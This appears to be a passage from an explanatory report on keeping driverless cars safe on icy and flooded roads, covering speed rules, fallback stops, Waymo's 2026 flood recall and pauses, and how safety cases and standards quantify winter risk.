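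They also fine-tuned the two new controllers for a small robot car and ran it on a track of tatami mats with artificial snow and patches of oil. The one that works directly from the image followed the track more steadily, but they give no measurements for this test. A small robot on oily mats is also weak evidence about a full-size car on a frozen road. Robust steering could complement the speed rule but can't replace it, because a car that stays in its lane can still hit a van stopped there.

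### When caution causes trouble

A cautious car can become a hazard. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that overly defensive driving confuses other drivers and blocks traffic, though they don't measure either effect. Large gaps also encourage other drivers to move into them, which forces the self-driving car to drop back again. If the self-driving car is travelling at 30 km/h, another driver may overtake it at 50 km/h. The overtaking car needs about seven seconds to gain 40 m and covers 100 m in that time, possibly on the wrong side of an icy road.

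Too much caution also reduces how many cars a road can carry. When Yang and colleagues tested following a steadily moving car on a clear day, the controller from earlier research kept an average gap of 51 m, compared with 24 m for the adaptive envelope. If every car were 5 m long and drove at 65 km/h, a lane would carry about 1,160 cars an hour with the larger gap and 2,240 with the smaller one.

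Poor uncertainty estimates can make this worse. Manchingal and colleagues put their network in a real racing car and used the network's entropy to limit the car's speed. The car drove at full speed when entropy was below 2.2. As entropy rose, the limit fell in steps to 60 percent, and at 2.6 the software cut the throttle completely. The highest possible entropy for the network's seven labels is about 2.8, so a small calibration error can take the car from full speed to no throttle. The car slowed almost to a stop at times, even on a regular track. The track had no other traffic, but on a public road the driver behind would have had no obvious reason to expect the car to slow down.

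The best approach is to be cautious only where there is a reason for it. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the ODD into small regions, such as flat dry roads or hills with patches of ice, and calculating safe distances for the worst conditions within each one. The car then no longer needs a 600 m gap in summer. It switches regions as its evidence changes. After rain or snow in freezing weather, it would prepare for ice even if it had detected none, and it would slow down before a bridge. The safety proof for a region is valid only if the car has chosen the right region, so some uncertainty remains.

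Caution of this kind adds little travel time. Crossing a 100 m bridge at 30 instead of 50 km/h takes about seven seconds longer, including gentle braking before and gentle acceleration after. The adaptive controller averaged 44 km/h on its successful snow runs without a car ahead.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also want regulators to set the assumptions, such as how hard the car ahead might brake, with different values for wet roads, snow and ice. Using the same values for all self-driving cars would make them more predictable and put developers under less pressure to choose smaller margins than their competitors. But if regulators chose an optimistic value for ice to keep traffic moving, the proof would no longer cover some real emergencies.

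The objection is therefore strong against a car that always assumes the worst, but weak against one that slows down on a road likely to be icy. Braking distances there are no shorter just because other drivers may go faster. A slow car is also much easier to avoid than a stationary one. On ice with μ = 0.1, a driver at 50 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to respond needs a gap of about 24 m to slow down behind a car doing 30 km/h, but 119 m if that car has stopped in the lane.

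## When should the car stop, and when should it stay off the road?

If a car loses its view of the road altogether, or comes to an icy hill too steep for its brakes, no speed is safe, and the car has to stop or turn back. A driverless car has to make that choice itself, while a driver-assistance system can leave it to the driver.

The car then aims for a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Engineers call the movement that gets it there a minimal risk manoeuvre. SAE International allows for several kinds. Depending on what has failed and where, the car may brake to a stop in its lane, leave the traffic first, or drive back to its depot. "Minimal" means the lowest risk among the available options, which may still be high on a frozen bridge in falling snow.

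### From slowing down to withdrawing the fleet

| Response | What should trigger it | Who can act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce speed | The car could not stop within its detection range | ADS | Useless if the road is impassable at any speed |
| Restrict the route | A forecast or another car's report makes ice likely on a bridge or hill | ADS or operations centre | The detour may be icy too |
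| Ask for remote help | The ADS is unsure about something a person could judge from afar | Remote assistant | Delay, and a view through the same dirty cameras |
| Leave the road | Sensors or grip are getting worse, but the car can still find a safe place | ADS | Needs a clear view and enough grip |
| Stop in the lane | The car cannot safely go on or reach a better place | ADS | Blocks the lane and may cause a crash |
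| Withdraw the fleet | A forecast, or similar trouble in several cars | Operations centre or authorities | Passengers lose the service |

The car doesn't have to try these in order. A forecast may justify a detour before the car leaves the depot, while a sudden loss of vision may force it to stop within seconds.

Only the ADS can respond that quickly. A passenger can call support but has no duty to drive. The operations centre can change routes for every car at once, and police or road crews can close a street. Regulators can also restrict a service. In November 2026, California temporarily barred Waymo from the state's freeways after a series of incidents, including one in which three of the company's cars entered an active construction zone (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026).

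### When every car asks for help at once

A remote assistant gives the car information or advice, such as confirming that a lane is closed, while the ADS keeps driving. Philip Koopman, who also worked on the safe gaps for icy roads, told Fortune (2025) that developers generally program self-driving cars to stop and ask for this help when they are unsure. This works if few cars need help at the same time.

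A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 tested that assumption. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Requests for confirmation piled up, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" and thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble.

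A sudden freeze could overload remote help in the same way as the power cut. Suppose 1,000 cars share 20 assistants, and each request takes one minute. If every car asks for help once an hour, about 17 requests arrive per minute, and the assistants can handle 20. If the streets freeze and all 1,000 cars ask within a few minutes, the last one waits about 50 minutes.

Waymo's remedy was to give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could make more decisions themselves. An operator could likewise tell every car that the streets have frozen. That would reduce the number of questions but leave more decisions to the ADS.

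A remote assistant may not be able to help, even if they answer at once. They see only snow if it covers the camera, and black ice looks like a wet road even through a clean camera. They can help if the operations centre has other evidence, such as road temperatures or a report from a car that has just slid, but their advice cannot increase the tyres' grip.

### What can hit a stopped car

Suppose the car's lidar ices over and the car stops in its lane on the frozen bridge. Another driver approaches at 50 km/h, sees it through the snow from 60 m away and starts braking 1.5 seconds later. At μ = 0.1, that driver hits it at about 39 km/h. Nobody appears to have published figures on how often drivers run into stopped driverless cars on ice, so for now the size of this risk has to be calculated.

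The danger grows the longer the car is stopped, and a recovery crew can take a long time to arrive in a storm. In an invented example where a vehicle arrives every 30 seconds and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting the stopped car, the chance of a collision is about 1 percent over five minutes and 11 percent over an hour. Hazard lights or a queue of stopped traffic would change these odds.

Creeping off the bridge may therefore be better than stopping on it. At 10 km/h on the same ice, with a half-second response time, the car can stop within about 5 m, so it needs to see only that far ahead. It covers 100 m in 36 seconds. A driver coming up behind at 50 km/h needs a gap of about 80 m to slow down in time, compared with 119 m if the car is stationary. If the sensors can't confirm that the next 5 m are clear, the car has to stop.

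A car may also fail to stay where it stopped. On a slope at angle θ, gravity pulls it downhill with a force of mg sin θ, and the tyres can resist with at most μmg cos θ. It stays put only if

tan θ ≤ μ.

The grade of a road, its rise divided by its horizontal length, is tan θ. With all wheels braked and μ = 0.1, a car can therefore stand without sliding on a grade of up to 10 percent. Many parking brakes lock only the rear wheels. If these carry half the weight, the limit falls to about 5 percent.

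Small changes in the ice can then set the car moving. If μ drops from 0.1 to 0.09 on the 10 percent grade, a car with all its wheels locked starts to slide and reaches about 11 km/h after 50 m. It can't steer while its wheels are locked. A car with two driven wheels carrying half its weight also can't pull away uphill on a grade steeper than about 5 percent, even if the fault that stopped it has cleared.

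A stopped car can also hold up people who urgently need the road. Arauz Peña, in *Waymo pauses robotaxi service in Dallas amid weather, safety concerns*, mentions reports of robotaxis blocking traffic during emergencies, including a shooting in Austin in April 2026. When many cars stop together, drivers may have no way round them. In one incident in China, at least a hundred taxis run by Baidu halted in traffic, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). Koopman asked what would have happened if the San Francisco power cut had been an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis in the road. Stopped cars could cause similar problems in an ice storm, when ambulances are busier and ploughed snow may leave only one usable lane.

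### A fallback needs sensors and grip

Pulling over is harder for the car than stopping in the lane. The car has to find the edge of the road, check that the shoulder is empty and make sure nobody is overtaking. Snow may hide the edge, and the shoulder is often more slippery than the lane because it gets less traffic and less salt.

At 50 km/h on the frozen deck, moving 3 m sideways before braking also takes more room, about 154 m including the response time, compared with 105 m to stop in the lane. If the car's sensors fail when it has confirmed only the next 60 m, either manoeuvre will take it beyond that distance.

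Backup equipment solves part of the problem. A second computer can take over from a broken one, and a radar may keep working when wet snow has covered the cameras. The car can also use a stored record of which parts of the shoulder were empty a moment ago, though a pedestrian may have stepped onto them since. A second brake system protects against a failed pump or valve, but both systems depend on the same friction between the tyres and the road.

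The car therefore has to keep a fallback available while everything still works. At 20 km/h, pulling over takes about 38 m, including the response time, which would fit within the 60 m the car has confirmed. A planner that slows down at the first sign of trouble can still choose later whether to stop in the lane or on the shoulder. If it waits until the sensors have failed, its only option may be to brake blindly in the lane.

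### The flood that the car detected

On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car without passengers came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph (64 km/h) road in San Antonio, Texas. Its software detected water that the car might not be able to cross, but the car slowed down and drove in. The flood swept it into a creek, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Nobody was hurt.

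Waymo restricted its service the same day, and four days later its Safety Board decided on a recall. Waymo owns all the cars and can change their software and maps itself, so the recall did not require taking them to a workshop. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company says the defect is that a car "may slow but not stop" for a potentially impassable flooded lane on a higher-speed road. The recall covers 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation automated driving systems, all of which Waymo estimated had the defect.

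The software detected the water but did not respond adequately. The public report does not state the cause, so it is unclear whether the software underestimated the water's depth or had no rule for stopping. A better depth estimate would fix the first fault, but the second requires a planner that keeps the car out of possibly impassable water until it has better evidence.

Slowing down makes sense when a lower speed reduces the hazard, as on a slippery but level road. But deep water can carry away even a slow car, and on an icy descent too steep for the brakes, entering slowly only delays the loss of control. A planner therefore needs a separate test for roads the car should not enter at all, and it has to apply that test while the car still has room to stop.

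As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed its cars' ODD, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them off higher-speed roads with an elevated risk of flooding. All affected systems had these limits by the end of 20 April. Waymo told KTRK that it was working on additional software safeguards (*Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road*, 2026).

NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 11 May. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the agency noted that Waymo had not supplied a final remedy and required an amended report describing one. No such report appears to be public as of early December 2026. Waymo may have improved the software since, but outsiders can't tell from the recall file whether a car that detects deep water will now stop.

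The weakness of the interim limits was that they depended on somebody predicting the flood. On 20 May, a month after they took effect, another empty Waymo got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. Waymo uses National Weather Service flash-flood alerts to plan its operations, but the car reached the water before any alert was issued. WSB-TV (2026) reported that several cars in the city got stuck or stopped moving because they couldn't gauge the depth, sometimes with passengers inside.

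### The pauses of May and November 2026

Waymo stopped its service repeatedly during the year, sometimes before a storm and sometimes after its cars were already in trouble.

| Start of pause | Place | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Late April | San Antonio | A car had entered a flood |
| By 21 May | Atlanta | A car had got stuck the day before |
| By 21 May | Austin, Dallas and Houston | Severe weather, current and forecast |
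| By 25 May | Nashville | Flood incidents and forecast rain |
| 18 November, about 11 a.m. | San Francisco Bay Area | Flooding had begun, and cars had stalled |
| 23 November, 4 a.m. | San Francisco Bay Area | Forecast storms and very high tides |

Waymo cited the forecast and "an abundance of caution" for the Texas pauses, according to the Associated Press' *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026). The Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* also reports a suspension in Nashville. Service in Atlanta resumed after about a week, and Waymo said it would decide on each of the other cities separately.

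The November pauses in the Bay Area are useful to compare because they were only five days apart. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026) reports that before the first storm, Waymo followed the forecast and reduced its fleet but kept some cars running. At about 10:20 a.m. on 18 November, one of those cars stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street. The car blocked one of the few passable lanes and made a traffic jam worse, according to Barmann's *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (2026).

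A passenger elsewhere in the city said his Waymo had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half. He could no longer reach customer support, and guessed that too many people were calling. Each stop may have been reasonable, but together they left him stranded in a flood. Waymo suspended the service about 40 minutes after the Oak Street car stopped.

For the next storm, the company announced a pause on Sunday and stopped service at 4 a.m. on Monday, before the worst weather. The city had asked people to avoid nonessential travel, which made the pause less disruptive, though it fell in Thanksgiving week. Pausing early keeps robotaxis out of floodwater almost by definition, so it provides no evidence that the cars can now handle a flood.

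### What carries over from floods to ice

All of this evidence from 2026 concerns water on the road, so it cannot be used to estimate how often a driverless car would misjudge ice. A software fix for floods might not help on a frozen bridge. Ice is probably also harder to detect, since black ice is harder to see than water spouting from a manhole.

The operational problems carry over better to ice. A car may detect a hazard but respond too weakly, alerts may come after the first car has arrived, and many cars may stop or need help at the same time. Ice is worse in one respect, because a car that recognises it through its tyres is already on it, whereas a car that recognises a flood can often stop on firm asphalt in front of it.

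### The ice storm of January 2026

A large winter storm reached several cities with robotaxis in late January 2026. Forecasters expected up to an inch (25 mm) of ice in Atlanta between Saturday 24 January and Monday morning. Georgia's governor declared an emergency, and officials asked all drivers to stay off the roads from Saturday evening.

On the Friday before the storm, the AJC asked the operators for their plans (*Robotaxis are all over Atlanta*, 2026). Waymo, the only one with a fully driverless service in the city, was monitoring the forecast and had made no changes by that afternoon. May Mobility, whose minivans carried a standby operator, said it would suspend service if needed. There appears to be no public account of what either company did once the ice arrived. The storm could have provided the most direct evidence on this question, but so far it shows only that both companies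 were prepared to wait until the day before.

The Atlanta-Region Transit Link Authority cancelled all Monday services on its regional commuter buses because of a forecast ice storm, and planned to resume them only once it had confirmed that conditions were clear and safe (*Winter Weather Travel Advisory*, 2026). These buses have professional drivers, so if self-driving cars also stay off the road in an ice storm, that is not a sign that automation in particular has failed.

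The ice also lasted longer than the storm. On Monday evening, the City of Atlanta's *Winter Weather Conditions and Safety Update* (2026) still warned of black ice on bridges, overpasses, shaded stretches and untreated roads. In Austin, the ice storm warning was due to end at noon on Sunday 25 January, according to the City of Austin (2026). The City of Austin's *Overnight Winter Storm Response Updates from Austin-Travis County Emergency Operations Center* (2026) reported that most major roads still had ice at 4 a.m. on Tuesday, 40 hours later. An operator that restarted when the warning expired could have sent its cars onto icy roads.

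### Withdrawing on a forecast

Withdrawing early works even if every other safeguard would have failed, because a parked car doesn't need to recognise black ice, estimate road friction or find a safe shoulder. It also stays out of the way of ploughs and ambulances.

Pausing service leaves people without transport, possibly when they need it most. Some will stay at home, but others will drive themselves or call a taxi with a human driver, and some of those cars will crash. A pause can therefore reduce the operator's crashes by more than it reduces total crashes. This objection is weaker when officials have told everyone to stay off the roads. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told TTNews that a pause was right in the short term, but that in the long term "you can't have a robotaxi service that can't function in inclement weather." This is especially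 relevant to Waymo's plans for cities such as Denver, where closing for every frost would mean closing for much of the winter.

How likely should ice be before an operator withdraws? Let C be the cost of a pause, L the expected harm from running the service on icy roads, and p the probability of ice. If a pause prevents all of that harm, it is worthwhile when

pL > C, or p > C/L.

If L is ten times C, the operator should pause when the chance of ice exceeds 10 percent. If closing only bridges and steep hills costs a twentieth as much as pausing and prevents half the harm, the threshold for closing them is (C/20)/(L/2), or 1 percent. These numbers are invented, but they give a reason to restrict routes on weak evidence and withdraw fully only on a serious warning.

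The rule needs a reliable p for the roads in question, and city-wide forecasts may not provide one. Waymo (2022) pointed out that weather stations are typically at airports and conditions can differ over short distances. One station in the San Francisco area is on a mountain 1,083 m high, above most of the region's clouds. Withdrawing cars therefore protects well against a major ice storm like Atlanta's but poorly against a single frozen bridge, so a car that operates in winter also needs its own defences.

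If the last passengers need 40 minutes to finish their trips and the cars need another 30 to reach the depot, the operator has to stop accepting new trips at least 70 minutes before the roads freeze. If it waits longer, the cars must either drive to the depot on ice or park wherever they can, as Waymo's did during the power cut.

Returning cars to the road requires better evidence than withdrawing them, because a forecast can't confirm that a particular bridge deck has thawed. The operator could send out a car with a trained driver to brake on the bridges most likely to hold ice, when no traffic is close behind. Braking at 3 m/s² without sliding would confirm that μ is at least 0.3 there, until the surface changes.

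## How is a safety argument for winter driving built?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a claim about the whole car, splits that into narrower claims, and supports each one with test results, calculations or driving records. For example, a safety case for sending cars back onto a thawed bridge would cover braking tests, the forecast, the lidar heater and the speed rule, among other things.

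A safety argument must show more than that each part is reliable. On the frozen bridge, the camera, classifier, planner and brakes could all meet their specifications and the car could still hit the van, because no component was required to determine whether the deck was frozen.

### What the standards cover

| Standard | What a developer has to do | Example on the frozen bridge |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Find and control hazards from hardware and software faults | The lidar heater fails without a warning |
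| ISO 21448 | Find and reduce hazards that arise without any fault | The classifier labels black ice "wet" |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Show that the data, training and tests of AI components support their safety requirements | The training images include no icy decks |
| UL 4600 | Build a safety case for the whole product and submit it to independent assessors | The argument depends on forecasts, repairs and remote staff |

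Under ISO 26262, a developer rates each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in the relevant situation, and whether a person could still control the car. The rating determines how rigorous the development has to be. But the standard assumes the specification is adequate. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with potholes. If nobody specified that the car should slow down for bad roads, hitting a pothole at full speed doesn't count as a malfunction. Likewise, driving at full speed on ice doesn't count as one if nobody specified that the car should slow down for ice.

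ISO 21448 deals with the safety of the intended functionality, so the developer must also question the specification. For Level 3 and above, it also suggests dividing the accepted risk for the whole vehicle into targets for its components. Werling and colleagues, who describe how BMW argued the safety of its first Level 3 system, find the standard vague on how to make this division. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that the AI components already have such targets. A developer can therefore follow the ISO documents and still have no good basis for deciding how often a classifier may mistake ice for water.

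This gap matters less for driver-assistance systems. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping assistant that may lose the lane once in 1,000 hours. If the software limits the steering force, the driver can usually correct the error, and ordinary road tests can confirm the rate. A driverless car has nobody to correct its errors, so the permitted failure rates are far lower and much harder to confirm.

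UL 4600, first published in 2020 and drafted under Philip Koopman's lead, covers products that work without human supervision. It mostly lists topics that the safety case must address, and a developer who leaves one out usually has to explain why. The standard doesn't specify how well a car must stop on ice, so assessors must judge whether the developer's own target is reasonable and whether the evidence shows that the car meets it.

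### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios in two ways, by whether the developer knows about them and by whether the car behaves hazardously in them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A wet, salted deck on which the car has stopped safely in tests | Black ice that the camera cannot distinguish from water |
| Unknown | A rare pattern of frost that the car would handle well | Meltwater that drips from a bridge cable on a dry day and refreezes in one lane |

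The last example became a known scenario once somebody wrote it down. Developers try to identify other unknown scenarios by driving, simulating and studying crashes. They then deal with the known hazards by improving the car or narrowing the ODD. They can never show that no unknown hazards remain, but they can show that new ones are getting harder to find.

A systematic search for triggering conditions starts from a hazardous behaviour, such as entering an icy bridge deck too fast to stop. For each part of the system, the developer asks what it relies on and what would undermine that. The camera relies on ice looking different from water, the lidar on a clear window, and the road weather model on recent data. The developer then estimates how often each condition occurs and decides whether to change the design, restrict the ODD or test further.

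Developers also have to examine conditions together, since the car in the bridge example could cope with black ice or an iced lidar but not both. Twenty conditions form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so developers have to choose which combinations to examine. They should start with pairs that have a common cause, because those conditions occur together more often than by chance. For example, a snowstorm can both cover the lidar and hide the lane.

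### A safety case for the frozen bridge

Suppose a developer's top claim for a Level 4 taxi is that, on bridges within its ODD, the car's failure to stop on ice causes less than one severe injury per 100 million driving hours. This limit and the details below are invented. Five narrower claims support the top claim.

| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **ODD:** the car never crosses a bridge in freezing rain | Service records and weather-station data | The rain starts before the forecast predicts it |
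| **Ice:** the car treats a damp deck as icy if the road weather model puts it below 0 °C | A winter of predictions compared with surface measurements | The model predicts 2 °C for a deck at −1 °C |
| **Range:** the car recognises when its detection range has shrunk to 60 m | Tests with iced windows and falling snow | Snow covers the mapped signs that the car uses as a reference |
| **Response:** the car enters an icy deck slowly enough to stop within its range | The stopping formula with μ = 0.1, and braking tests on ice | Friction is below 0.1, or the deck slopes |
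| **Fallback:** if the car misses the ice, a speed limit that the operations centre sends out on frosty nights still slows it down | Logs of when the limit reached each car | The limit relies on the same weather model |

Safety engineers call the entries in the last column defeaters. Some would make a claim false, while others would only mean that the evidence doesn't support it. For example, braking tests on a cold ice rink are weak evidence that the car can stop on melting ice, even if it can.

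The response claim fails if the ice is slightly more slippery than assumed or the road slopes slightly downhill. With a range of 60 m, the formula gives a maximum speed of 37 km/h at μ = 0.1, from which the car stops in 59 m. But Navin and colleagues measured an average of 0.09 on bare ice, which raises the distance to 65 m. A 2 percent downhill slope at μ = 0.1 raises it to 72 m. If the developer lowers the entry speed to 30 km/h, the car needs 55 m even with μ = 0.09 and a 2 percent downhill slope. The claim then holds for those conditions, but on a level deck it still fails below a friction of about 0.065. The safety case should record that remaining doubt.

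The developer could allow for the weather model's error by treating every damp bridge deck as icy when the model predicts less than 3 °C. That would cover the error in the table, but the car would drive very slowly over many bridges that were only wet. A temperature sensor on the bridge would be more precise and would also give the fallback a separate source of temperature data.

The ODD claim can also depend on the state of the car. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) proposes a "Minimum Equipment List" of parts that must be free of faults in a given mode, and says that one system may have several such lists and ODDs. A taxi with a broken lidar heater could then keep working within an ODD that excludes bridges on frosty nights, and return to the full ODD after repair.

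Researchers at the University of York have published guidance, known as AMLAS (2021), for building this kind of argument for machine-learning components. It has six stages, each of which produces part of the argument: define the component's role, set its safety requirements, manage the data, train the model, verify it, and deploy it. For a road-surface classifier, the data stage would require the developer to justify that the images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Images from dry Californian roads would be neither relevant nor complete. Verification must use data the training team has not seen.

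A companion guide, SACE (2022), covers the whole autonomous system. One of its eight stages addresses operation outside the defined context, so a developer who excludes freezing rain from the operational design domain (ODD) must still explain in the safety case what the car does if freezing rain starts partway through a trip. The guidance structures the argument but can't supply the missing winter data, and a developer could complete every stage with weak evidence.

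### From failure rates to a risk estimate

Werling and colleagues estimate the risk from a short-lived scenario by multiplying four numbers:

injury rate = λ · p_b · p_c · p_i.

Here λ is how often the scenario occurs, p_b the probability that the system then behaves hazardously, p_c the probability that this leads to a collision, and p_i the probability that the collision injures someone.

Suppose the taxi comes to an icy deck with a stopped vehicle on it once in 100,000 hours. It misses the ice one time in 10, and the speed limit from the operations centre fails one time in 20. If the two failures are independent, p_b is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. Suppose also that the car then always hits the vehicle, and that one such collision in 10 causes a severe injury. The result is

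10⁻⁵ × 0.005 × 1 × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour,

or one severe injury in 200 million hours. The top claim permits one in 100 million, so the case appears to succeed with room to spare.

But the ice check and the speed limit use the same weather model. If the model is wrong about the deck, both are likely to fail. Suppose the speed limit fails half the time, instead of one time in 20, when the car has missed the ice. The estimate rises tenfold to one severe injury in 20 million hours, five times the permitted rate, although neither safeguard has become less reliable on its own.

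Shared causes also affect sensors. Werling and colleagues describe a car that brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. To avoid giving the first sensor a failure probability of zero, the calculation adds one to the misses and two to the encounters, which gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two sensors fail is

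p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ = 0.000011.

Testing the complete system without using knowledge of its design would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same figure, so understanding the design reduces the data needed by 99 percent. That reduction depends entirely on the camera and lidar failing independently. If wet snow blinded both together in one encounter in 10,000, the probability of failure would be about ten times higher, but a sample of 1,000 encounters would have a 90 percent chance of including no such case.

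Bad weather can also make both a hazard and the car's failure to detect it more likely, so multiplying their average rates can understate the risk. Suppose a car spends 1 percent of its time in snow. It meets a stopped obstacle once in 100 hours in ordinary weather and once in 10 hours in snow, because more cars have broken down or crashed. It misses 0.1 percent of obstacles in ordinary weather but 20 percent in snow. Multiplying the averages over all driving time gives 33 missed obstacles per million hours. Calculating the misses separately for each kind of weather and adding them gives 210. Werling and colleagues warn of this problem and recommend either using cautious estimates or splitting the scenario into narrower ones. Ice makes the problem worse because it makes a late stop more likely and the resulting impact faster.

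### Simulating the uncertainty

For serious hazards, the BMW framework replaces single averages with a stochastic simulation, which draws many cases at random from estimated distributions. Applied to the bridge, it would work like this:

1. Estimate how friction, traffic, speed and weather vary, including how they vary together.
2. Measure how the distance at which each sensor detects the van depends on these conditions.
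3. Draw one combination at random, calculate whether the car hits the van and how fast, and convert the impact speed into a probability of injury.
4. Repeat this many times, average the results and multiply by the rate of the scenario.
5. Add up all scenarios and compare the total with the accepted risk.

Werling and colleagues keep the detection distance as a continuous number instead of counting each detection as a pass or a fail. On the frozen deck, detecting the van at 90 m instead of 60 m would lower the impact speed from 34 to about 20 km/h, but a pass-or-fail test would score both collisions the same.

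Engineers then use a sensitivity analysis to find which inputs affect the result most. They have to improve the system if it varies too much, and collect more data if they know too little about it. For the taxi, halving the number of missed icy decks would halve the risk, but using a separate source of road temperatures for the speed limit could cut it by up to nine-tenths. The simple calculation above is enough to show this, so such a calculation is worth doing even with rough numbers.

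BMW defines acceptable risk by a "positive risk balance", meaning that the average injury rate should be lower with the system on than with human drivers. The framework adds a safety factor and counts only crashes that the system causes. With made-up figures of 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours, the human rate would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour across all hazards. The framework then gives each hazard a share of the system's total allowed rate.

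In one of the paper's examples, a stationary vehicle partly blocks the lane once every 50 hours, and one collision in 10 would be fatal. To keep deaths from this scenario below one per billion hours, the system may fail at most once in two million encounters. In the same paper, the risk of a tree falling just in front of the car is acceptable without any countermeasure because this happens so rarely.

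Leaving ice out of the operational design domain (ODD) lowers the car's risk, but it can also make the safety target stricter. Human drivers have fewer accidents on the remaining roads, so the car has to beat a lower accident rate.

The framework is the most complete public method of its kind in the literature covered here, but it has not been shown to work for ice. BMW's system drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, with a driver who can take over on request, and the paper's simplified version of it does not operate in rain. Applying the framework to a driverless taxi in Minneapolis would require distributions of friction and sensor icing that nobody appears to have published, and any errors in them would carry over into the simulation.

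### Numbers or reasons?

Werling and colleagues argue that even approximate calculations often lead to more consistent decisions than purely qualitative assessments. Using numbers also makes disagreements easier to notice, because two engineers may both call black ice "rare" when one means once a winter and the other means once a night.

A precise total can still be inaccurate because it leaves out unknown hazards, which have no rate to add. The BMW figure also excludes ordinary software bugs, because there is no broadly accepted statistical measure of software reliability. The framework relies on the development methods in ISO 26262 to address bugs. As the taxi example shows, a single wrong assumption about independence can change the total by a factor of ten, which is likely more than the error in most of the measured inputs.

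A qualitative argument can cover what cannot be expressed as a rate, such as the reasons for thinking two temperature sources will not fail together. Its weakness is that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that it is. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. According to the official review, a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" had undermined the work on its safety case. A winter safety case could go wrong the same way if the team already believes the cars handle snow well.

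Independent reviewers who look for defeaters are the best protection against this, and they help with quantified cases too. For winter driving, developers should calculate the risk from known hazards, state a range for it, and argue separately about dependence and unknown hazards. A single figure for the whole winter would hide the weakest parts of the argument. Regulators have not settled on one approach. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposed text for UN guidance lets manufacturers choose how to show that their car matches a careful human driver and does not presume that any approach is better.

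### Updating the case after release

Every claim in a safety case is a prediction that operating data can contradict. Developers track measurements called safety performance indicators to check the claims. Lagging indicators count harm, such as crashes and injuries, while leading indicators provide evidence sooner by counting warning signs, such as near misses.

GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a European Commission study that tested such indicators on recordings of human drivers, including 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving slightly better than the time left before a collision did (AUC 0.88 versus 0.83). A fixed threshold for either would be misleading in winter, because the safe gap depends on each car's grip.

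Indicators tied to particular claims are more useful. For the taxi, the developer could count how often the car treats an icy deck as wet. In the safety case, the developer assumed one such miss in 10. If inspections after the first frosts find 40 icy decks and the car missed 9 of them, the formula used for the three sensors gives a miss rate of (9 + 1)/(40 + 2), or 24 percent. If the real rate were 10 percent, nine or more misses would occur by chance less than 2 percent of the time. Even if failures are independent, the estimated risk now exceeds the limit in the top claim, so the developer should restrict the cars before investigating. BMW's framework likewise allows for switching the system off on certain stretches of road.

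The inspections are essential because the cars' own logs would undercount the misses. A winter may pass without incident only because no van was standing on the bridge.

Operating data can also give a rough idea of how likely new kinds of problems are. If 30 of 2,000 recorded winter problems are each the only one of their kind, the chance that the next problem is of a new kind is about 30/2,000, or 1.5 percent. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. It assumes that conditions stay the same, so a developer has to restart the count when the service expands to a colder city.

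### What regulators require

The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first global rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules are two texts with much the same technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, such as EU members and Japan. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country in that group decides whether to make it national law.

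Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

The UN Regulation and the Global Technical Regulation (GTR) on automated driving systems both require a safety case, an audited safety management system and monitoring after release. An automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Driver-assistance systems fall under separate rules, such as UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024).

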